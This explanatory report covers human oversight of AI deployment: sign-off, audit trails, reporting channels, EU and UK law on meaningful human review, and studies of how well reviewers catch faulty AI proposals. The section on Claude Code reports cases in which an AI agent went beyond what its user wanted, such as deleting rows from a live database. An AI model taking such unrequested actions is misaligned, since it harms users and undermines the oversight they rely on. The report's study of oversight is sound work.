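# Human Sign-off, Audit Trails and Reporting Channels in AI Deployment

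## What a deployment decision is and how people oversee it

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, read medical scans, write software and pick people for investigation. Each of these uses involves a series of *deployment decisions*, which are decisions to release an AI system, to put it to a particular use, or to let one of its outputs or actions take effect. Laws and company policies often require a person to take part in such decisions. This participation is usually called human oversight.

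Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its operation, output or context of use creates a risk that calls for action. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

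A person in that position may approve everything without changing anything. Required sign-off, audit trails and reporting channels can help prevent this. How much they can achieve depends on the decision and who makes it.

### Three levels of decision

The deployment decision with the widest reach is whether to release a model or a finished system. The *developer*, which EU law calls the "provider", is the organisation that builds the system and makes it available. It decides whether to release the system, to whom, and with which safeguards. For the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions in many fields, the EU has a Code of Practice that developers may sign to show how they meet their legal duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires a full risk-management process at every major deployment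 decision, such as a new release or a significant update. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must also submit a report on the model's risks before release.

Several people inside the developer share this work, and a launch should not depend only on the word of the executive who wants it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must allocate: risk ownership (managing the risk), risk support and monitoring (helping to manage the risk and tracking it), risk oversight (supervising), and risk assurance (checking that the whole arrangement is adequate).

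In the next stage, adoption, a *deployer* (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work) decides to use the system for a given purpose, such as sorting emergency patients or ranking loan applicants. The deployer also decides which people the system will score, what score triggers an action, and whether a member of staff must approve the action first. These choices determine much of what happens later. In Canada's federal government, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person whom the head of the department names, responsible for meeting its requirements, which begin with an impact assessment. According to the law firm Osler, the head of the department or the Treasury Board may also have to approve the system, depending on the level of impact.

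The narrowest deployment decision is whether to let a single output or action take effect. This is the job of a *reviewer*, who checks what the system proposes and approves or refuses it. Even an approval that looks clerical can be an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes assessing a benefit application and launching an investigation into someone's conduct in this category, and the directive applies even where a system automates only part of the work.

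Some choices are harder to classify. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, issue refunds without human approval. The manager who switched off the approval step decided on thousands of individual refunds at once, as part of adopting the system. Lowering the score at which a system acts is also a new adoption decision, even if the software stays the same.

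Reviewers can refuse an output, but they cannot change the scoring. Developers can, but they rarely see individual cases. A reviewer therefore sees a fault in the model as a series of separate proposals, each of which may look reasonable on its own.

### Who decides and who looks on

Developers, deployers and reviewers make the decisions, and other people oversee their work. A board supervises the executives who release or buy a system, and it may make the largest decisions itself. Auditors check afterwards whether the safeguards worked. Regulators enforce the rules and can order corrections. The people affected, such as patients or benefit claimants, usually have no say at any level, even though wrong decisions harm them.

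Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by time and scope. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops single outputs, as when a radiologist amends an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people study many cases together and then retrain or redesign the system, for instance because its accuracy has drifted. In compliance oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts; the paper's example is a hospital officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining. One person may hold several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a wrong finding can also report the pattern to the people responsible for the whole system.

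Sharing oversight can weaken it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of the two formally appointed overseers would take responsibility, because each could assume that the other was checking.

### An invented example: the housing office

Suppose a city housing office that pays housing benefit to low-income residents wants to buy an AI system. The system would score every claim for signs of fraud and propose the highest-scoring claims for a check. In a check, the office asks the claimant for bank statements and other proof, and it may withhold payment until they arrive. A caseworker must approve each check before it begins. The office expects 12,000 approvals a year, or 50 on each of 240 working days. One caseworker handling them all in a seven-hour day would have a little over eight minutes for each.

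The developer, a software company, decides to put the system on the market. The housing office is the deployer, and its director decides whether to adopt the system and at what score a claim goes forward. The caseworkers are the reviewers. The city council, which serves in place of a board, is an observer, as are the city's auditor, the national regulator and the claimants.

If a caseworker wrongly approves a proposal, an honest tenant can fall behind on rent while the office reads bank statements. Wrongly refusing one means the office keeps paying a fraudulent claim. If caseworkers approve every proposal, claimants get the same treatment they would have gotten from the software alone, and the city also pays for the caseworkers' review.

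### Sign-off, audit trails and reporting channels

A *sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval, which a deployment decision must have before it takes effect. In the housing office, the director signs before the system goes into use, and a caseworker signs before each check. Others can verify an approval only if the office also records the information and reasons behind it. If the office records only names and dates, an auditor who finds 12,000 approvals cannot tell whether the caseworkers read the claims or clicked through them, and a claimant who challenges a check cannot learn what the caseworker knew.

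That record is the *audit trail*, a chronological account from which an outsider can reconstruct each action, who or what took it, on what basis and with whose approval. For the housing office, it would link each claim to its score, the information on the caseworker's screen and the caseworker's answer. A reader could then see patterns that no single approval would show, such as claims from one district making up most of the checks, or a caseworker approving forty claims in ten minutes. The trail does little good unless someone reads it and has a way to report what they find to a person who can act.

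A *reporting channel* is a set route by which a concern or incident reaches someone able to act on it, leaving a record of what that person did. Suppose a caseworker notices that the system keeps proposing checks on claimants who have recently changed banks. The caseworker can refuse those checks one by one but cannot correct the scoring. Gaube and colleagues have an overseer in this position flag the risk to the people who oversee the system as a whole. Whoever receives the report must have the authority to pause the system or have it changed, because a help desk without that authority cannot fix the problem. The channel also relies on the audit trail, which can confirm the caseworker's suspicion, and on sign-off, because the director must decide again whether to approve the system before it resumes.

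### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires parts of all three instruments for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment. A stand-alone system can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential public benefits.

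The housing office's system would belong on that list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count housing benefits as essential and discuss a case similar to the invented one, in which a system flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent and a human case handler takes over. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a developer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A system that only identifies which official should assess an application falls outside the class. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, so details may still change.

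For high-risk systems the Act divides the duties between developer and deployer. The developer's are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 16*, a reproduction of the legal text, and the deployer's in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The main ones are these:

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Shows through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements; registers it | Follows the instructions for use; if a public authority, uses no system that lacks the required registration |
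| Human oversight | Indicates the oversight measures | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Logs | Keeps the automatic logs under its control | Keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Risks and incidents | Corrects the system and informs those concerned | Suspends a system that may present a risk; reports risks and serious incidents to the developer and the authorities |
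| People affected | Meets accessibility requirements | Tells people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them |

Public authorities must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

Human oversight is the duty that the developer and the deployer are most likely to leave to each other. The developer indicates the oversight measures, and the deployer decides how to organise its staff to carry them out. Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. The "necessary support" it requires could be read to include time, but the article does not mention time. A housing office could therefore appoint trained caseworkers with full authority to refuse and still send them more claims than they can read.

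A deployer can also legally become a developer. If the housing office used a general-purpose chatbot to rank claims for fraud, it would be giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and under Article 25 the developer's duties would pass to the office. The chatbot's maker would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and provide access for testing. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker avoids this obligation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

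These high-risk duties are law, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. The Act originally set their start for 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, however, has applied since August 2025, so EU law already governs the release of large models.

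Systems already on the market have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules will apply to them only after a significant change in design, except that developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union clarified in the amending regulation that a system counts as already on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model was placed on the market or put into service. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, the housing office could install the same unaltered product in 2028. Subject to data protection law, it could then put 12,000 proposals a year before its caseworkers until August 2030 without Article 26 applying to any of them.

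## When human participation is meaningful

A caseworker who clicks "approve" 50 times a day formally takes part in 50 decisions. Their participation is *meaningful* if they have six things: authority to change or refuse the decision, relevant expertise, access to the evidence in the particular case, time, freedom from pressure, and willingness to use their authority. Many reviewers have the expertise or the evidence, but not both. Their willingness depends on their own motives and on how managers treat refusals. A deployer can fail to meet any of these conditions and still keep the sign-off step.

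### How each condition fails

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes several real cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One concerns whether staff have the authority to override an algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but in some centres local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Where managers prohibited overrides, advisers could not correct the mistakes they spotted.

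Judges have authority but can lack the knowledge to interpret a risk score. Courts in the Basque Country use a score, first developed for the police, that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites reports that judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret the score, and that some followed it uncritically.

Experts also need *access to the evidence*. Suppose the housing office's screen shows a claimant's name and a fraud score of 87 out of 100, but no payment history or reasons for the score. Even a caseworker with twenty years' experience of housing fraud would be unable to use that experience to assess the case.

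The *time* a reviewer needs depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Content moderators who work for social media companies' subcontractors have seconds to decide whether a post is harmful, which is the harder kind of question.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how *pressure* can undermine human review. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override them, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

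Reviewers can lack *willingness* even when nobody pressures them. In 2025 experiments summarised by the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

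Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. For example, an expert can manage with a little less time because they read a claim faster than a novice. But a reviewer who isn't allowed to refuse sign-off can't participate meaningfully, however much time or expertise they have.

### In the loop, in control, or consulted

Companies often describe a system with a reviewer as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that this phrase confuses being informed with being in control. Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop receives information, but normally nobody expects them to act on it. In a control loop, such as when a person steers a remote robot, the person's instructions change what the machine does next. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when people use the phrase to make a system look safe although the human has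 no evident effect on its decisions.

A person is in control, rather than merely in the loop seeing what the system does, when they meet the six conditions and can stop or change the result before it does harm. Much depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If the housing office's checks start automatically after 24 hours unless a caseworker objects, they will start without review when the caseworker is off sick.

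Consulting someone should not count as getting their sign-off, because whoever controls the decision may ignore their advice. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Consultation can still improve a decision if someone in control listens.

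### What the law counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where a deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

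The word "solely" in Article 22 gives deployers a reason to add a person. Once a human genuinely takes part, the article no longer applies and the deployer needs none of its three exceptions. Wilson and colleagues add that people the article doesn't protect may learn very little about what the human in their case did.

Under the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines do not address whether reviewers have enough time or face pressure from managers.

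In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to some scores that a human acts on later. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A person who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain their score, but it gave only a general account, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the agency owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

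The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". But if the housing office's caseworkers approve practically every proposal, a court could apply the same reasoning and treat the score as the decision, even if the caseworkers signed off on it.

The deployer may also have to prove that its human review was meaningful. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard these drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

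The EU is negotiating over Article 22, which was still unamended in early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Researchers whose study Turki reports think this would have strengthened Uber's position. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

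Member states have been reluctant to go that far. In May, the Council of the EU (2026) drew up a compromise text that kept Article 22 worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February.

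The United Kingdom has already rewritten its version of the article in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, although anyone judging it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation in March 2026. According to an article on recruitment published by the legal directory Chambers, the ICO's approach means that employers must have a human who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. A reviewer who looks only at appeals would fail that test. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence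 that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

A British deployer faces milder consequences than an EU one if its human involvement turns out not to be meaningful. The ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Most fully automated decisions are now lawful if the people affected can learn of them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less reason to add a reviewer in name only, but the person affected must more often object before anyone looks at their case.

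Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027, mainly concerns design. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A system can have all these features even if no reviewer uses them. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for giving oversight to people with the training and authority to use them.

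The EDPS goes beyond both laws, though its paper offers no legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. A reviewer who carefully considers all the data but makes the decisions no better could therefore satisfy the GDPR guidelines without meeting the EDPS's definition. The EDPS also recommends that deployers presume a system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

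### Two philosophical accounts

These tests mostly concern a reviewer and a decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. It is mainly about autonomous weapons, where there may be nobody to approve a particular strike, and it sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

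The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. The second, *tracing*, is that each outcome leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

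The housing office could fail at tracking even if a caseworker signs every decision. Its director wants to check claims that are probably fraudulent. If the software picks out people who have recently changed banks, it no longer follows the director's reason, and 50 approvals a day will not help unless the caseworkers notice. Tracing fails if the director and caseworkers do not understand the score and the developer does not know how the office uses it. But software that automatically blocks duplicate payments could meet both conditions without a reviewer, as long as a manager understands its limits and answers for its errors.

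Tracking is hard to assess because someone must decide whose reasons count. If an insurer wants to cut costs, software that rejects as many claims as possible tracks the insurer's reason perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that only *moral* reasons are relevant, but an auditor would still have to decide which reasons are moral.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the overseer and are easier to apply. They require four things:

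- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person has the information needed to understand and judge the situation.
- **Self-control:** the person can act on their own judgement.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks that they are there to reduce.

Causal power requires more than formal authority. If a caseworker may refuse any check, but the software puts refused claims back in the queue and proposes them again the next day, the caseworker has very little power over the result. Epistemic access includes both expertise and evidence. Lack of time can reduce both epistemic access and self-control.

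Fitting intentions are harder to define. The EDPS, which adopts the four conditions, cites Robodebt as a failure of intentions because staff were working towards targets. One could equally say the targets took away their self-control. Which condition is said to have failed affects the remedy, because retraining staff would do little if management kept the targets. The EDPS warns against leaving individual operators solely responsible for meeting the conditions.

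### Three hard cases

Suppose a caseworker reads every claim properly for a month and every proposal is sound. Their record looks the same as that of a colleague who approved everything without reading. The careful caseworker's participation is meaningful under the six conditions, because they would have refused a bad proposal, but not under the EDPS's definition, because their work improved nothing.

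Counting refusals helps to distinguish the two caseworkers. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is faulty and a caseworker catches every fault. At 50 proposals a day, the chance of a day without a refusal is about 60%. Over 1,000 proposals, or 20 working days, the chance of no refusals drops to about 1 in 23,000. A month without refusals therefore suggests that the system is wrong much less than 1% of the time or that the caseworker is missing faults. The approval record cannot show which is true, but slipping some proposals with known faults into the queue could.

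**An expert refuses, and a manager always overrules them.** The expert may have knowledge, evidence, time and courage, but is only being consulted, so it is the manager's participation that needs testing. If the manager reads the expert's reasons, looks at the claim and disagrees, a human has still made the decision, perhaps badly. If the manager just restores whatever the software proposed, the decision is in effect the software's, even though two people have signed for it. Constant overruling doesn't prove that this is happening, because the expert could be consistently wrong. The manager's written reasons would be better evidence.

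**A signatory reads only the AI system's own summary.** The signatory has authority and may have plenty of time, but can check only whether the summary is internally consistent. If the system misread a bank statement, its summary will probably repeat the mistake and make the proposal look well supported. Directors and ministers often sign on the strength of summaries too, but a human assistant who summarises a file can notice that the software got something wrong.

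A clear explanation may even make human review less accurate. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A signatory could reduce this risk by opening the original documents in a sample of cases, and in every case where a mistake would be serious.

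### Cigna's batch denials

In a real case at the American health insurer Cigna, the reviewers were well qualified. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's software flagged claims for tests and treatments that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A caseworker in the housing office, with eight minutes per claim, would have 400 times as long for each one.

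The doctors had medical training and the formal power to approve payment, but they lacked time and did not open the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims, did not prevent care because patients had already received it, and used simple sorting technology instead of AI. The type of technology makes little difference to whether the doctors' participation was meaningful, because a doctor who does not look at a patient's file cannot correct a wrong denial from either kind of system.

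The system also fails the tracking test if the review was meant to find out whether a particular patient needed the treatment. The software responded to a mismatch between two codes, and nobody looked at the patient's circumstances before the denial.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed. Some of the plaintiffs' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that this wording allowed the software-driven process, but the judge was not persuaded. The ruling did not establish that Cigna was liable.

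State legislatures also began to regulate how insurers use software to refuse care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, reserves decisions on medical necessity for a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional. It covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid the law by arguing that its tool is not AI. But Cigna's doctors were also licensed, so a rule about who signs would not by itself have stopped the batch denials. California also requires the tool to consider the patient's own clinical history. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial on grounds of medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer that wanted to comply only on paper could still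 give its doctors very little time.

### Capacity or better outcomes?

The six conditions test what a reviewer is able and prepared to do. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for it to succeed. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails. In *error detection*, the person finds and corrects the system's mistakes. In *synergy*, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

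People can pass a capacity test and still not improve decisions. The housing office could appoint experts, give them an hour per claim and protect them from their managers, and they might still overrule sound proposals and approve bad ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. An organisation can also document capacity much more easily than it can provide it, for example by writing a power to refuse into a job description.

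Judging by outcomes would expose both problems, but it fails in other ways. A very accurate system leaves even an excellent reviewer with little to improve, and a careless reviewer can get lucky. Judging by outcomes also requires the office to know which decisions were wrong, and often it won't. A caseworker who refuses to check a fraudulent claim may never learn that it was fraudulent. Averages are of little use to an individual. The Uber drivers wanted someone to hear them and consider their cases, and they would have had that complaint even if human reviewers made Uber's fraud decisions no more accurate overall.

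Capacity is therefore the better test for a single decision. A claimant can reasonably demand that somebody was able to refuse, and a court can examine this without knowing how thousands of other cases turned out. To judge the arrangement as a whole, the office also needs to look at outcomes, because they are the best evidence that caseworkers can actually refuse. If caseworkers with ample time and full authority let most known faults through, the office should suspect that they lack the knowledge, the evidence or the will to refuse.

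## How well people review what AI systems propose

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of faulty or harmful items that they stop. It does not appear in an organisation's ordinary records, because people do not log faults they have not noticed. Researchers measure it by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Anthropic's test of manual approval

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Under manual approval, it asks the user's permission before acting. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how well people answer these requests.

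Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

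The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an AI classifier that checks actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like *approval fatigue*, a decline in attention after being asked to approve many mostly harmless items. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and do not show any one person tiring. Testers who rushed may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The housing office also handles 50 approvals a day, but a caseworker there would have minutes for each one.

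The test has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. It reported how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how many safe ones, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were "clearly" dangerous, and real ones may be harder to judge. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the tester study. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

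The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to care, which probably lowered their detection rate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online crowdworkers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that resembled their own job. A developer protecting their own company's database might therefore catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though we cannot tell from the experiment how many more.

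Anthropic also studied real use, where people have something to lose. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise its figure even if they reviewed carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

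### Why people approve prompts but refuse plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people approve prompts by reflex but scrutinise plans.

Attention could explain part of the gap. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, each of which interrupts other work and often contains a line of code. Plans come less often, are written in ordinary language, and arrive before the agent has done anything. They are also easier to refuse, because refusing a command can stall a half-finished task.

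Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as wanting a different design or having described the task badly. Most commands are routine steps in work the user has already requested, so there is usually no reason to refuse them. Even a perfectly attentive user would therefore approve a larger share of commands than of plans.

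A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a single command for others. If more people caught it in the plan, the format would be helping them notice. The 97% and 39% figures can't answer this question because they don't distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones.

Users' settings suggest that permission prompts annoy them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at least once bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. A company that tracks only how users answer prompts therefore misses those who no longer see them.

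### Why approval rates say little

The table compares how four reviewers would handle 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. The second reviewer has the same detection rate as Anthropic's testers and never refuses a safe request.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests let through | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |
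| Catches 13.6% of them | 7 | 43 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 50 requests at random | Usually 0 | Usually 50 | Usually 50 | 99.5% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who lets 43 harmful requests through have approval rates less than half a percentage point apart. The reviewer who refuses at random is useless but has exactly the same approval rate as the perfect one.

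In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses, then:

approval rate = 1 − *hd* − (1 − *h*)*f*

When harmful requests are rare, the detection rate, *d*, barely affects the approval rate. If *h*, the share of requests that are harmful, is 0.5%, raising *d* from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. Wrongly refusing one safe request in 200 lowers it by about the same amount.

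This also makes Claude Code's 97% approval rate weaker evidence that users are careless. If one prompt in 200 were harmful, users who refuse 3% would refuse six prompts for every harmful one. Most of those refusals would have to be for other reasons, such as a safe command that wasn't what the user wanted. Careful and careless users could both approve 97% of prompts, and the tester study is much better evidence of carelessness.

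Setting a target for refusals would make matters worse, because caseworkers in the housing office could meet it by refusing claims at random. Their records would then look like those of excellent reviewers.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault placed among real items to test whether reviewers catch it. Researchers know how many errors they planted, so the detection rate is the share of them that reviewers catch. Anthropic's study used one seeded error per tester.

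The housing office could seed one invented claim for every hundred real ones, or 120 a year. Each would have a high fraud score but a file that already explains the suspicious payment, so a caseworker who read the file would refuse the check. If the caseworkers refused 90 of the 120, their detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error from about 67% to 82%.

The office could then estimate what it had missed. Suppose the caseworkers also refused 30 real proposals that turned out to be faulty. If they catch 75% of such faults, there were probably about 40 faulty proposals, of which about ten were approved. This estimate works only if the seeded claims are as hard to spot as the real faults.

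Judging one caseworker takes fewer seeds if they perform very badly. Someone who misses ten out of ten seeds almost certainly has a detection rate below about 26%. But ten seeds cannot reliably distinguish a caseworker who catches 70% from one who catches 85%.

Seeding has practical problems. If the invented claims use odd names or contain unusually obvious faults, caseworkers learn to recognise them, and the measured detection rate is too high. Seeds also cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. The office must intercept every approved seed before it has consequences, and it should count how many sound proposals caseworkers refuse, because otherwise they could score perfectly by refusing everything. Planting too many seeds would also make caseworkers think the system is wrong more often than it is.

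### Doctors given wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

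All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI output. The training evidently did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Hospitals would not normally use an AI system that is wrong half the time. A lower error rate could make doctors less suspicious of each recommendation, so each wrong answer might do more harm in practice.

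A study of mammograms found a much bigger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not the reliability of any hospital's system.

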